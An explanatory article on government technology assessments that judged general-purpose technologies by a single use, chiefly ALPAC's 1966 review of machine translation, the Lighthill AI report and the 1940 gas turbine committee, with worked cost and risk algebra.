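# Government technology assessments that judged a general technology by one narrow application

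## Technology assessment and general-purpose technologies

A technology assessment is an organised study of what a technology can do, what it is worth and what harm it may cause. Governments and legislatures commission such studies to help them decide whether to pay for research, buy a machine or pass a law. Some of the best-known assessments judged a technology with many possible uses by looking closely at one. In 1966 a US committee judged the computer processing of language largely by whether machines could translate scientific papers for government readers. In a survey published in 1973, a British mathematician judged artificial intelligence (AI) largely by the state of robot building. Both got a good deal right about the use they examined, but what their findings implied for other uses was a separate question, and it is easy to confuse the two.

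### What an assessment is for

The term "technology assessment" came into common use in the US Congress in the 1960s. Emilio Daddario, who chaired the House subcommittee on science, defined it in 1967 as a form of policy research that gives the policymaker a balanced appraisal and uncovers desirable, undesirable and uncertain consequences. He distinguished it from forecasting and said it was meant to aid judgement, not replace it. His definition appears in the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020).

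He also thought a study would be more useful if the policymakers it served outlined the problem for the study team beforehand. He expected studies to emphasize short-term effects that natural science can measure, because experts can predict those with some confidence. Both ideas are sensible, but they tend to focus a study on policymakers' present needs and on whatever is easiest to measure.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, defines technology assessment more broadly. Its *Technology Assessment Design Handbook* (2021) calls it a thorough and balanced analysis of an innovation's primary, secondary, indirect and delayed interactions with society, the environment and the economy. No team could cover all of these for a technology with hundreds of uses, so someone has to narrow the scope.

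The sponsor usually helps set an assessment's scope, and sponsors have different needs. Some are funding agencies. Britain's Science Research Council, which paid for university research, was receiving more and more applications for work on AI, and its chairman asked the mathematician James Lighthill for an outsider's view. Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues (1973) published the result, with replies, in what became known as the *Lighthill Report*. Other sponsors want to use the technology themselves. The US Department of Defense and the Central Intelligence Agency needed translations, and together with the National Science Foundation they sought advice from the National Academy of Sciences' Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), which produced *Language and Machines* (1966). Ministries commission reviews to plan industrial policy. Legislatures want help with laws and budgets.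 According to GAO, members of Congress use its assessments to direct money to gaps in research, inform legislation and develop national strategies.

Congress created its own Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972, after years of complaint that the executive branch had all the experts. One senator had objected in 1963 that committees relied on testimony from the scientists who would spend the money. OTA's *Annual Report to the Congress* (1996) describes a board of six senators and six representatives, equally divided by party. The office produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents, and a report generally took 18 months or longer. Congress stopped funding it in 1995, during a wider drive to shrink government. Critics had called the office slow and said that it duplicated others' work.

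GAO began making technology assessments in 2002 and formed a dedicated science and technology team in 2019. Several European parliaments have similar offices. In late October 2026, five members of the House introduced a bill for a new Congressional Office of Technology, the latest of several such attempts. The bill specifies no funding and would require the office to answer questions within two weeks (Will 2026, *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway*). That deadline would address the old complaint about slowness but leave little time to look beyond the use a member asks about.

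### General-purpose technologies

Most inventions have only one use or a few. Economists call a small group with much wider uses general-purpose technologies, and usually identify them by three criteria that Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg proposed in 1995. The technology spreads to most sectors of the economy, it keeps improving and so keeps lowering costs for its users, and it makes further inventions easier in the sectors that adopt it. Jovanovic and Rousseau use these criteria to compare electricity with information technology. The National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018) also counts steam engines, semiconductors and the Internet as general-purpose technologies.

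The computer shows all three marks. The economist Nathan Rosenberg recalls in *Uncertainty and Technological Change* that ENIAC, the first electronic digital computer, had 18,000 vacuum tubes and was more than 100 feet long. It broke down often because all the tubes had to work at once. Later computers were far smaller, cheaper and more reliable, and faster by many orders of magnitude. Their uses also spread well beyond arithmetic. In 1966 ALPAC reported that industry had programmed computers to justify and hyphenate newspaper text, and in 1972 Lighthill cited a British firm that was selling equipment to measure metal grains and blood cells from microscope images. These uses also show the third mark, since printers and laboratories were inventing things they could not have built without the computer.

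In 1949, by contrast, people expected the computer to serve only for rapid calculation in a few scientific and data-processing settings. A reviewer who assesses a technology in its first years cannot observe any of the three marks, because each describes a development over decades. Reviewers of language processing and AI also faced the open question of whether either was a single technology, which Lighthill made the centre of his survey.

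### Two questions that look alike

A sponsor can ask a panel of experts two questions. The purchasing question is whether a particular body should buy or fund a technology now to meet its own needs. The technology question is what a technology can do or become across all its uses.

The purchasing question concerns a particular buyer, job, price and date. Reviewers can answer much of it by counting how many pages an agency needs in English each year, what human translators charge, and how long a person takes to post-edit (correct) machine-translated text. The answer holds for that buyer and goes out of date when the price falls or the quality rises. The technology question can't be settled this way, because reviewers have to consider uses that have no customers yet and improvements that nobody has made. A sound answer will usually be a range of possibilities, with reasons for thinking some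 more likely than others.

GAO has separate guides for technology readiness and technology assessment. The readiness guide (GAO, 2020) is meant to help ensure that new technologies in weapon systems, satellites and nuclear plants work as needed, which is at least a large part of what a buyer needs to know. The technology assessment handbook includes different sample questions, such as what alternative applications a technology has and whether its status varies by application or sector.

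The purchasing question and the technology question are equally worth asking. An agency with a translation budget has a duty to ask what it is getting for its money, but a sound answer to that question can be a bad answer to the question of what the technology could become. In the late 1940s, Thomas Watson Sr., the president of IBM, rejected the idea of a large market for computers. Rosenberg argues that Watson was not necessarily far wrong about the computers of the time, since few organisations had any use for vacuum-tube machines that filled a hall. But Watson failed to anticipate the demand for small, cheap and dependable machines. Economists call this latent demand, and a survey of present customers will not find it because it appears only when price or quality improves.

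### The parts of a review

Reviews follow roughly the same steps, though rarely in strict order. GAO warns its teams that the work is iterative and that they may have to revisit early decisions.

A review starts from its terms of reference, the written statement of what the reviewers must decide, for whom and within what limits. GAO suggests setting the limits by the maturity of the technology, the time frame, the economic sector, the geography or the kind of effect. Staff and time also limit a review. Lighthill undertook to describe how AI looked to a lay person after two months of reading and discussion, which ruled out examining every branch of the subject in depth.

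The next step is to choose a test application, the one use by which the reviewers will judge the technology. Sponsors do not always make this choice. ALPAC's members reasoned that an agency could support language research either as a challenging field relevant to its mission or as a route to early practical gains, and they concluded that the agencies' motive had mostly been practical. They had some excuse for treating translation as the whole field, since most of the funded research on language processing at the time aimed at full-scale machine translation (Hutchins 1996). Lighthill instead arrived at robot building by dividing AI into three categories.

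Reviewers then measure worth and harm. For worth, they look at cost, speed, accuracy and the size of the demand, nearly always in comparison with whatever already does the job. For harm, they estimate the likelihood and severity of an accident or misuse, often with no record of past cases. Even a narrow, well-chosen measure can mislead. In 1940 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences considered the gas turbine as an aircraft engine, for which weight per unit of power was a good measure. The committee estimated that a turbine would weigh 15 pounds per horsepower, against slightly over one pound for existing piston engines, and concluded that it was quite impractical. Within a year, Rosenberg writes, the British were running one at 0.4 pounds per horsepower. The committee's estimate was too high by a factor of nearly 40, so it was wrong even about the use it had set out to examine.

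Going from the measurements to a statement about the technology requires an inference. Reviewers may state it in a single sentence, and sometimes they leave it for readers to make. GAO tells its teams to document the areas they left out, because decisions about scope may affect the conclusions they can draw. This takes little effort and makes the inference easier for readers to check.

Assessments differ in the kind of recommendations they make. Some of GAO's assessments give policymakers several options, and under the handbook, teams should not reduce these to a single overall ranking. ALPAC told its sponsors what to support. Lighthill left detailed, costed recommendations to the council's own committees, but he predicted that AI would split into separate fields over the next 25 years. A council with little money is likely to treat such a prediction as advice.

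The effect on budgets or law comes last, and the reviewers do not control it. The sponsor may act on the findings, and so may people who had no part in setting the question. Harvey Brooks, who chaired the academy's committee on science policy, recorded a fear among ALPAC's colleagues that its report, "read in isolation", might end support for research in computational linguistics, although ALPAC had recommended only a reduction in support for short-term work on translation.

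### The historical cases

Official judgements of this kind run from the first computers to the first experiments with altered genes.

| Year | Country | Sponsor | Technology | Test application | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1940s | Britain, United States | Public bodies that paid for early machines | Electronic computer | Existing scientific calculation | A few machines would meet the demand |
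| 1966 | United States | Department of Defense, Central Intelligence Agency, National Science Foundation | Automatic language processing | Translation of scientific text for government | No useful machine translation in immediate prospect, and no pressing need for it |
| 1973 | Britain | Science Research Council | Artificial intelligence | Robot building | No real unity as a field; general-purpose programs as remote as ever |
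| 1974 | West Germany | Federal research ministry | Biotechnology | Industrial fermentation | Worth public support, chiefly as an extension of fermentation |
| 1976 | United States | National Institutes of Health | Recombinant DNA (the joining of genes from different organisms) | Laboratory experiments | Research may proceed under containment rules |

The computer row fits the category most loosely because it covers the prevailing view before 1950 and several separate estimates, not a single commissioned report. Biotechnology has two rows because West German reviewers were mainly concerned with its value and American reviewers with its dangers.

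Reviewers may misjudge what a technology is worth, typically because they count only one customer's demand. In medicine, for example, doctors first used beta-blocking drugs for two heart conditions, irregular rhythm and angina. By the 1990s, according to Rosenberg, they were prescribing the drugs for more than 20 conditions, including alcoholism and gastrointestinal bleeding. A panel that had considered only the first two uses would have greatly underestimated the drugs' value.

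A narrow test can also make a technology look better than it is. In 1954, researchers from Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated machine translation on simple, selected sentences. Ten years later, four systems translated an ordinary Russian article on space biology, and their output was less readable than that of the 1954 demonstration. ALPAC called early results like those of 1954 "deceptively encouraging".

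Reviewers may also misjudge what harm a technology can do. If they study one route to an accident, they learn little about the others, and a finding that a laboratory is safe does not show what a factory or an army might do with the same technique. A panel can also overestimate a vivid danger, and researchers then work for years under rules to prevent something that later proves to be a small risk. Evidence about a technology's worth does not help much with either error, since a panel could be right about every use that people want and still overlook one that injures them.

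## Why a verdict on one use does not carry over to the technology

Reviewers who judge a whole technology by measuring one use are assuming something about all the uses they did not measure. Simple algebra shows how much they have to assume, and the amount differs for worth and for harm.

### Worth

Suppose a technology has *n* uses. Let *v*₁ be the value of the first use, meaning what its users gain after paying for their machines, and so on up to *v*ₙ. Let *C* be the common cost of development, which someone has to pay however many uses follow. The total value is then

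*V* = *v*₁ + *v*₂ + … + *v*ₙ − *C*

If reviewers find that one use is worth less than the cost of developing the technology, that use does not justify the development by itself. To conclude that the technology as a whole is worth less than it costs to develop, they must also know that all the other uses together are worth less than the shortfall. This must remain true as the technology changes, because the value of every use depends on price and quality. A poor result on one use therefore justifies rejecting the technology only if the other uses are worth little or nothing and the technology will not improve.

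A good result for one use is much stronger evidence about the whole technology than a bad one. Leaving aside harm to other people, no use has a negative value for long, because users who lose by it stop. So if *v*₁ is larger than *C*, the total is positive whatever the other uses turn out to be worth.

A hypothetical machine costs $50 million to develop and sells for $1 million. Ten laboratories would each get $3 million worth of work from one, and twenty insurance companies would each get $1.5 million. Five thousand small firms would each get only $150,000, so none would buy one at that price. A second round of development, for another $100 million, would cut the price to $100,000.

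| | Buyers | Worth to each buyer | Net gain at a price of $1 million | Net gain at a price of $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use 1: laboratories | 10 | $3 million | $20 million | $29 million |
| Use 2: insurers | 20 | $1.5 million | $10 million | $28 million |
| Use 3: small firms | 5,000 | $150,000 | none | $250 million |
| Cost of development | | | $50 million | $150 million |
| Total value | | | −$20 million | $157 million |

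A panel that looks only at the laboratories finds a gain of $20 million against a cost of $50 million and advises against the machine. At the first price, the panel is also right about the whole technology, because the insurers add only $10 million to the gain. The second round of development reverses the result, and most of the difference comes from small firms that a survey of current buyers would not include.

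The second round costs $100 million and saves laboratories $9 million. As long as the panel counts only laboratories, improving the machine looks like an even worse idea than building it, so foreseeing the price cut would not have helped this panel.

The example assumes that the second round works. If it might fail, a funder who commits to both rounds spends $150 million for a certain return of $30 million and a possible further $277 million. That breaks even when the chance of success is about 43%. A sceptical panel could reasonably put the chance lower and say no, but it would then be relying on a judgement about future prices and small firms, which it can't draw from the laboratories' results.

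### Harm

Profits from one use of a technology can cover losses from another, but a safe use does nothing for the people injured by a dangerous one. Those people also cannot simply stop using it, since they may never have chosen to use it.

The probability that at least one use of a technology causes a serious accident in a given year is at least as large as the probability for the riskiest use, and no larger than the sum of the probabilities for all the uses. This is true however the uses are connected.

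One dangerous use is enough to make a technology dangerous, but reviewers learn almost nothing about the other uses by showing that one is safe. Suppose they establish that *h*₁, the risk from use 1, is 1 in 10,000. They then know only that *H*, the risk from the whole technology, is at least 1 in 10,000, which is too low a bound to be useful. If a use they left out carries a risk of 1 in 10, *H* is at least 1 in 10. If use 1 itself carries that risk, *H* is also at least 1 in 10, however safe the other uses are.

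A verdict on one use can carry over to other uses that share the same source of danger. If the only worry about a fuel is that it might ignite in storage, a good storage test covers everyone who stores it. But the test provides little evidence about what happens when someone finds a different way to burn the fuel.

Reviewers need to be most careful with findings that one use of a technology has little worth or does little harm, since these do not generalise to its other uses. A government that finds one dangerous use may be able to restrict that use and permit the others, so the finding alone is not enough reason to ban the technology. Whether it can do this depends on how easily people can move from a permitted use to the forbidden one, which is a separate question from how dangerous the forbidden use is.

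### Why the other uses are hard to list

In his 1996 paper, Rosenberg argued that reviewers usually can't list a technology's other uses in advance and make a rough estimate for each, even after the technology has been shown to work. If they could, judging it by one use would not matter much.

One reason is that the first versions of a technology are primitive. The American pioneers of the video recorder, RCA and Ampex, mostly thought of it as equipment for television stations and gave up before they had a truly usable product. Matsushita and Sony then made thousands of small improvements in design and manufacture, and the machine became one of Japan's largest exports. Some American developers had also seen a possible home market, but according to Rosenberg, the Japanese firms' manufacturing experience made them confident that they could get the cost down.

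The value of an invention may also depend on another invention that does not yet exist in usable form. Patent lawyers at Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company, at first refused to patent the laser because light waves had never mattered in communications. They were right about the telephone system they knew. Optical fibre existed in the early 1960s but could not yet carry telephone calls. The best transatlantic cable of 1966 carried 138 conversations at once, and the first fibre-optic one, in 1988, could carry 40,000.

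The laser also had no obvious predecessor, so there was no list of existing jobs to start from. Radio shows that an apparent predecessor can be just as misleading. Guglielmo Marconi thought of radio as a telegraph for places that wires could not reach, and expected his customers to be shipping lines, newspapers and navies sending private messages. When someone proposed public broadcasting, a future leader of the industry could think of no regular use for it except Sunday sermons.

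Rosenberg calls this ignorance rather than uncertainty, because decision-makers often lack even a rough probability distribution over the outcomes. A funder can use the calculation above to work out that the invented machine needs a 43% chance of success, but may have no good way to tell whether the real chance is 5% or 80%.

However, this kind of ignorance is not a reason to say yes, because a panel that assumes large hidden benefits is guessing just as much as one that assumes there are none. Rosenberg also points out that the vast majority of attempts at innovation fail, and he chose his examples, which he calls anecdotes, from technologies that became important. Some technologies disappoint after a promising start. The supersonic airliner Concorde flew superbly but cost British and French taxpayers the equivalent of several billion dollars. The prospects of communications satellites fell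 unexpectedly in the 1980s, when optical fibre arrived. Older rivals can also improve. Between 1850 and 1880, when steamships were already competing for cargo, builders of wooden sailing ships cut the crew their ships needed by two-thirds.

### The gas turbine committee of 1940

Rosenberg's best example of an official error is the National Academy of Sciences' gas turbine committee of 1940. He says it was set up to judge the turbine's prospects in aircraft, but the US Navy had asked about ships, which is why his source is a 1941 publication of the Navy's Bureau of Ships.

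A gas turbine compresses air, burns fuel in it and sends the hot gas through a turbine. The turbine drives the compressor, and whatever energy remains can turn a shaft or leave the engine as a jet. Frank Whittle, the British air force officer who designed the engine, recalled in *The Whittle Jet Propulsion Gas Turbine* (1945) that the main argument against it was that too little energy would remain. Available metals limited the gas temperature, and the compressor and turbine both wasted a good deal of energy. Whittle noticed that people took the usual low efficiencies for granted.

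The engine's net output is very sensitive to the efficiencies of its turbine and compressor. Suppose the turbine delivers 100 units of work and the compressor takes 80, which leaves 20. If the turbine delivers 5% more and the compressor takes 5% less, 29 units remain, a gain of 45%. Modest errors in estimating the components' efficiencies can therefore cause a large error in estimating the engine's output.

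The US Navy became interested in gas turbines through the work of three Swiss firms, which were developing them during the 1930s for locomotives and power stations. In 1938 a reserve officer, Warren Noble, sent the Navy's Bureau of Engineering an account of this work. Simpson and Sawyer, two US Navy commanders, call his assessment "startlingly enthusiastic" in *The Prospects of Gas Turbines in Naval Propulsion* (1950), and write that the Navy almost immediately asked for a National Academy of Sciences committee to study the turbine for naval propulsion. The committee submitted its report, *Investigation of possibilities of gas turbine for marine propulsion* (1940), to the Secretary of the Navy on 10 June 1940. The title leaves little doubt that the committee's remit was marine propulsion.

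After almost two years of study, the committee recommended that the Navy develop gas turbines for ships, including building and laboratory testing a turbine that could run continuously at 1,500 degrees Fahrenheit. The Navy accepted, and in December 1940 it negotiated a contract with Allis-Chalmers for a 3,500-horsepower test unit. In 1942 it ordered two more laboratory models from other firms.

The committee also considered aircraft. NASA's *Model Research* (2024), a history of the agency's predecessor, quotes the committee's finding that such an engine "could hardly be considered a feasible application to airplanes" because it would weigh too much. The committee reached this conclusion despite its expertise in aeronautics. Its members included Theodore von Kármán, who worked at the aeronautical laboratory of the California Institute of Technology.

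The two verdicts can be reconciled, because a gas turbine weighing 15 pounds per horsepower, as the committee estimated, would have been far too heavy for an aircraft but not for a ship. Simpson and Sawyer put the steam machinery of the warships they studied at 16 pounds per horsepower, so a gas turbine would have weighed about as much as the plant it might replace.

The estimate probably came from turbines on the ground. McCutcheon (2023), in *The Northrop Turbodyne (XT37)*, writes that the industrial gas turbines American engineers knew weighed about 13 pounds per horsepower, and that this turned Army planners against gas turbines for aircraft. In 1923 Edgar Buckingham of the National Bureau of Standards had calculated that a jet would burn about four times as much fuel as an engine with a propeller at 250 miles per hour, the highest speed then in prospect. He was right about that speed,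 but he too assumed that an aircraft turbine would resemble the heavy machines used with blast furnaces and boilers, although engineers already had the means to build much lighter ones.

An aircraft engine has different requirements from a power station. According to NASA's *Engines and Innovation* (2023), Whittle saw that the cold air at high altitude makes the engine more efficient and that the aircraft's forward speed helps to compress the incoming air. Durability also matters less in an aircraft. Simpson and Sawyer report that by 1950 a working life of 500 hours was suitable for an aircraft turbine, but users on land and at sea had not been willing to accept it. Engineers who started from industrial turbines were thus working from the requirements of customers who cared much less about weight.

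Some Americans had already begun to reason differently. *Exploring Unknown Technology*, an account of jet research at the government's Langley laboratory, describes a meeting there in April 1940, two months before the committee reported. One of the staff had reworked Buckingham's problem for speeds around 500 miles per hour, and the six engineers present agreed that jet propulsion deserved new experiments. They were considering a jet without a turbine and did not anticipate Whittle's engine, but they had seen that a verdict reached at 250 miles per hour might not hold at 500. In August 1940 the aircraft maker Northrop offered the Navy a turbine of about 2,500 pounds that would give 2,000 horsepower in normal running, or 1.25 pounds per horsepower without the propeller gearing. This was a paper estimate from a company that wanted a contract, so it deserved some suspicion, but it was much closer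 to the truth than 15 pounds per horsepower.

A jet aircraft had flown in secret in Germany on 27 August 1939, more than nine months before the committee submitted its report. Whittle's engine first flew on 15 May 1941. Rosenberg's figure of 0.4 pounds per horsepower looks too favourable if he means this engine. Air & Space Forces Association's *The Great Jet Engine Race . . . And How We Lost* (1982) gives the engine's weight as 623 pounds, its thrust as 850 pounds and the aircraft's speed as 334 miles per hour at 5,000 feet. Multiplying thrust in pounds by speed in miles per hour and dividing by 375 gives about 757 horsepower, or roughly 0.8 pounds per horsepower. On this measure the committee's estimate was too high by a factor of about 18 rather than nearly 40, and the engine was still lighter for its power than a piston engine.

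The committee gave separate verdicts on separate uses, which is good practice, rather than condemning the technology after testing it in one. Its error concerned aircraft, a use the Navy had not asked about. The members seem to have made a closely related mistake by applying a weight from one family of uses to another with different requirements. The case is therefore a useful illustration of the faulty inference, but a weak example of a narrow review that led to the rejection of a whole technology.

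It also shows that uses are not independent, though the simple sum for *V* might suggest they are. In Britain the aircraft engine came first, and *British Naval Gas Turbines* dates serious consideration of the turbine for ships to Whittle's success in 1941. In the United States, Simpson and Sawyer were proposing by 1950 to put adapted aircraft turbines into warships. They reasoned that a warship spends 99% of its operating life at less than a third of full power, so light, short-lived turbines could supply the extra power on the rare occasions it was needed. They calculated that this would save about 260 tons on a 60,000-horsepower ship. Part of the turbine's value at sea therefore came from its development for aircraft, the use that the committee had thought hardly feasible.

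### When the inference is sound

A verdict on one use does carry over when the tested use is representative, meaning that the other uses need the same things from the technology in about the same proportions. If twenty agencies want the same kind of document translated to the same standard, a careful trial at one is good evidence about the other nineteen. Reviewers can check whether a test is representative by listing what each use requires. They can't list requirements for uses nobody has thought of, so the claim that a test is representative is safest for a technology whose uses have been stable for some time.

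The inference also holds when the test application is the easiest use, because a machine that can't do the least demanding job can't do the harder ones either. But a use may be easy in one respect and hard in another. Ships could carry a much heavier turbine than aircraft could, but they needed one that lasted longer and burned little fuel at low power, so failure in one use would not have ruled out success in the other. Even when a machine fails at the easiest job, the verdict applies only to its present version, unless the obstacle is a physical limit that no improvement will remove.

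The corresponding test for harm is the technology's most dangerous use. A technology that proves safe in that use is probably safe in others, provided the reviewers have identified the most dangerous use correctly. Reviewers often choose a use because it is common or already under way, and neither is a reason to think it is the most dangerous.

Judging a technology by one use is harmless when the decision concerns only that use, because nobody has to generalise. A navy deciding whether to pay for ship turbines needs an answer about ships, which the 1940 committee could have given without mentioning aircraft.

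## How the sponsors' need became the test of machine translation (ALPAC, 1966)

By 1963 three US agencies had been funding machine translation research for nearly ten years and wanted advice on what to do next. That October the director of the National Science Foundation, acting also for the Department of Defense and the Central Intelligence Agency, asked the National Academy of Sciences to form a committee. The sponsors gave the committee $59,000, and it first met in April 1964.

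John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories chaired the committee. The other members who served to the end were the psychologist John Carroll, the linguist Eric Hamp, the computer scientist Alan Perlis, and David Hays and Anthony Oettinger, who had both done research on machine translation. According to Hutchins's *ALPAC* (1996), Hays and Oettinger had left that research because its progress disappointed them. The committee therefore knew the field well, and although none of its members was still building a translation system, it heard evidence from several people who were.

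ALPAC's remit covered research and development "in the general field of mechanical translation of foreign languages", but its members narrowed it in their preface. Research on language processing could be supported for its scientific value or for early practical gain, and they adopted the practical ground because it had motivated much of the existing support. On that ground, research had to show a clear promise of cutting costs early, improving performance substantially or meeting an operational need.

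ALPAC looked for an early practical gain from machine translation among the agencies that had funded the research. Much of what those agencies needed in English was Russian science. When the committee compared costs, it considered only Russian-to-English translation, explaining that most earlier research had aimed at it. It thus judged a general field by whether a computer could serve American government readers of Russian material better than the translators they already had.

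This was a reasonable test for a buyer, but ALPAC's own evidence suggests that the United States was an unpromising place to look for demand. In a sample of 3,000 papers from *Physics Abstracts*, 76% were in English and only 14% in Russian. The committee observed that English-speaking scientists generally need translations less than scientists with any other native language. It meant this as a warning against overestimating American demand, but the observation also implies that a similar committee in almost any other country would have found a greater need.

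### How much translation the government needed

ALPAC estimated that the government spent about $13 million a year on translation, including $5.3 million on agencies' own translators and $3.6 million on commercial firms. Including private work, the national total was about $22 million. The Air Force's Foreign Technology Division, which ran the government's main machine translation service, had spent $270,000 on that service in seven months.

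Translators were plentiful. The Joint Publications Research Service, a government bureau that sent work to part-time translators at home, had 4,000 of them under contract and used about 300 in an average month. The US Employment Service had about 500 translators on its Washington rolls and no requests for a full-time translator. Agencies paid from $9 to $66 per 1,000 words, and some translators would work for $6.

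The committee found no emergency in translation. It was puzzled that anyone would spend substantial sums to mechanise a small, depressed industry with fewer than 5,000 workers. It also suggested that heavy users of Russian papers should learn to read them in Russian, which studies indicated would take a scientist 200 hours or less.

These figures describe the market at existing prices, and some of the committee's other evidence suggests that demand would have been higher at lower prices. In an earlier congressional survey, 45 information centres had reported that a lack of translators limited their work. ALPAC wrote to all 45 again and received 25 replies. Nine clearly confirmed the problem, and seven of those blamed a lack of authorised posts. The committee concluded that this was a budget problem for the agencies and no concern of offices that funded research. But an office that wanted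 more translation and couldn't afford another translator would probably have bought cheaper translation.

The best evidence of latent demand came from a programme under Public Law 480. The United States sold surplus crops abroad for local currencies that it could not convert into dollars, and it spent some of the money on translators in Israel, Poland and Yugoslavia. Demand for these translations was five times what the programme could supply. ALPAC refused to count this as a shortage because "the demand for almost any free commodity is insatiable".

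The committee was right that people ask for free things they would never buy, so the requests did not prove a shortage at the market price. But the practical purpose of machine translation was to lower the price, so it would have been useful to know how many requests would have remained at, say, $2 or $5 per 1,000 words. ALPAC did not try to find out. The programme cost the equivalent of $1.5 million in 1965 and met about a fifth of the demand. Meeting the rest at the same rate would have cost about $6 million, nearly half of what the government spent on all translation.

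ALPAC's better argument against extra demand was that readers had no time for more translations. People told the committee that intelligence agencies would not have enough analysts to use them, and it had not met one intelligence organisation that was asking for more money for human translators. It also suspected that much existing translation was wasted. American referees who assessed translated Soviet papers would have accepted 76% of those on cancer but only 31% on physiology and 23% on biophysics. The committee therefore wanted agencies to translate on request, and preferred services that charged their users. Cheap, rough translation might have helped by letting readers decide whether a paper deserved a good translation, but the committee did not consider this use.

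### How well readers understood the output

ALPAC defined machine translation as using an algorithm to turn machine-readable text in one language into useful text in another, with no human translation or editing. By this definition, nobody had yet translated general scientific text by machine. In 1962, after eight years of work, researchers at Georgetown University still needed post-editing to produce useful text, and the Air Force post-edited its machine translations too.

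D. B. Orr and V. H. Small of the American Institutes for Research had compared how well people read the same Russian documents as human translations, as raw output from the Air Force system, and as that output after post-editing. ALPAC reported their results as differences from the human translation.

| Compared with human translation | Accuracy | Reading speed | Comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
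| Physics, raw output | 10% lower | 21% slower | 29% lower |
| Physics, post-edited | 3% lower | 11% slower | 13% lower |
| Earth sciences, raw output | 16% lower | 21% slower | 25% lower |
| Earth sciences, post-edited | 5% lower | 11% slower | 23% lower |

Post-editing recovered more than half of the lost comprehension in physics but very little in earth sciences. These results are poor compared with human translation, but raw output that gave 71% of the usual comprehension might still have been useful to readers who would otherwise have had no translation. The committee had already decided that few such readers existed.

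Carroll ran a more elaborate experiment for the committee. He used six English translations of a Russian book about machines and thought, three by people and three by computers, and drew 144 sentences at random from four passages. Eighteen Harvard undergraduates who knew no Russian and eighteen people who read scientific Russian well rated all 144 for intelligibility from 1 to 9. Each rater saw only one of the six versions of each sentence.

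After rating a translated sentence for intelligibility, the rater read the original, or a careful English version of it, and rated how much it added to what the translation had conveyed. A high rating meant that the translation had lost much of the original's meaning. This let Carroll measure fidelity separately from intelligibility, though on average the two were very closely related.

The students gave the human translations average scores of 8.30, 8.21 and 7.36 for intelligibility, and the machine translations 5.72, 5.50 and 4.73. A score of 5 meant a reader could get the general idea only after considerable study. Some machine-translated sentences scored higher than some human ones, but every machine translation was clearly worse on average than every human one. The experiment could also distinguish a good human translation from a mediocre one.

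This is strong evidence that raw output was bad in the mid-1960s, and Hutchins, who criticises much else in the report, accepts that it was. The samples ALPAC printed are further evidence, including one in which guinea pigs became "maritime piglets".

### Post-editing

The evidence on post-editing was much less clear. ALPAC asked 23 translators to translate one passage of the same Russian book and to post-edit a machine translation of another passage. Eight found post-editing harder than translating, eight found it easier, six found it about the same, and one rated it between easier and the same. The average speed was 8.7 words a minute for both tasks.

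The averages don't show how much fast and slow translators differed. The four fastest translated 16.3 words a minute but post-edited only 10.4, while the four slowest translated 5.3 and post-edited 8.5. The committee concluded that post-editing wastes a skilled translator's time and may help a slow one. Some of this difference may come from how it was measured, because the committee ranked people by a single timed translation. Anyone who did unusually badly on that passage would probably have seemed to improve on the next.

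In the main text, ALPAC admitted that the difficulty and cost of post-editing were hard to assess. It then quoted at length a translator who had spent at least as long editing a machine translation as he would have translating from scratch. Hutchins objects that the committee stressed the negative side of an inconclusive study. He has a point, although a buyer would have been right to notice that post-editing saved no time on average.

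The committee also asked seven editors to rank the writing in ten finished translations, five from the Joint Publications Research Service and five from the Air Force. Four of the Air Force translations were post-edited machine translations, and the fifth was an unedited human draft. Out of a possible 700 points, the Service's translations averaged 470 and the post-edited ones 355. The unedited draft came last, with 80. Carroll calculated that the difference between the two agencies was not statistically significant, but in the main text the committee reported only that the Service's translations were better.

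### What each method cost

ALPAC compared costs for an imaginary agency with 50 analysts who each read 1,000 words of Russian a day. Over 220 working days they would read 11 million words. Most of the cost figures came from the consulting firm Arthur D. Little's study of the Air Force's service.

| Method | ALPAC's rating of quality | Cost of 11 million Russian words |
|---|---|---|
| Agency's own translators | Good | $440,000 |
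| Contract translators | Fair to good | $350,000 |
| Joint Publications Research Service | Fair | $240,000 |
| Raw machine output | Unsatisfactory | Over $80,000 |
| Post-edited machine output | Fair | $400,000 |
| Translators with computer-made glossaries | Excellent | $310,000 |

Post-edited machine translation looks like a bad purchase here, since the Service could supply text of similar quality for much less. It was also slow. The Air Force took an average of 109 days to deliver a translation, or 44 days for an urgent one, while the Service promised 50 pages in 15 days. But the computer caused little of this delay. It translated about 7,500 words an hour, so an average document of 8,000 words took slightly more than an hour. ALPAC acknowledged that the rest of the time went mostly to post-editing, production and waiting in queues. The 109 days are a fair measure of the service a customer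 received, but they are almost no evidence of how fast a machine could translate.

The committee also overstated the price gap. It said the Service could do the Air Force's work for less than half the price, apparently by comparing $16 per 1,000 English words with $36 per 1,000 Russian words. A Russian text grows by about 35% in English, so the Service's price was $21.60 per 1,000 Russian words, or 60% of the Air Force's $36. But the $36 left out overheads and the cost of the computer, so the Service's price was less than 60% of the Air Force's full cost.

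ALPAC required less evidence for the method it liked best, which used computers to help human translators. At a West German military translation office in Mannheim, translators underlined the technical terms in a text, and a computer printed a list of equivalents in the order they would need them. In a small trial, translators without such a list took 66% longer on average, so the list saved about 40% of their time. The committee assumed a saving of 50%, though it acknowledged that it had no specific costs for this kind of system. Yet it wanted proof of savings before anyone imposed raw machine output on readers.

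### The break-even number of readers

Raw output was by far the cheapest method in the table, but it made extra work for every reader. ALPAC weighed one against the other with a formula:

*S* = *C*ₕ − *C*ₘ − *WN*(*T*ₘ − *T*ₕ)

*S* is the saving per 1,000 Russian words from using raw machine output. *C*ₕ and *C*ₘ are the costs of human and machine translation, *W* is the hourly cost of a reader's time, *N* is the number of readers, and *T*ₘ and *T*ₕ are the hours it takes to read 1,000 words of machine and human translation.

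The Service charged $21.60 and the machine cost $7.63. A reader's time cost $10 an hour, and the committee assumed that 1,000 words took 0.08 hours to read in a human translation and twice that in raw output. Each reader therefore lost 80 cents' worth of time:

*S* = 21.60 − 7.63 − 10*N*(0.16 − 0.08) = 13.97 − 0.80*N*

With one reader, machine translation saved $13.17 per 1,000 words. It saved 37 cents with 17 readers and lost 43 cents with 18, so it broke even between the two, a point Hutchins rounds to 20. One agency told the committee that it made 175 copies of about 90% of its translations. At 175 readers, the formula gives a loss of about $126.

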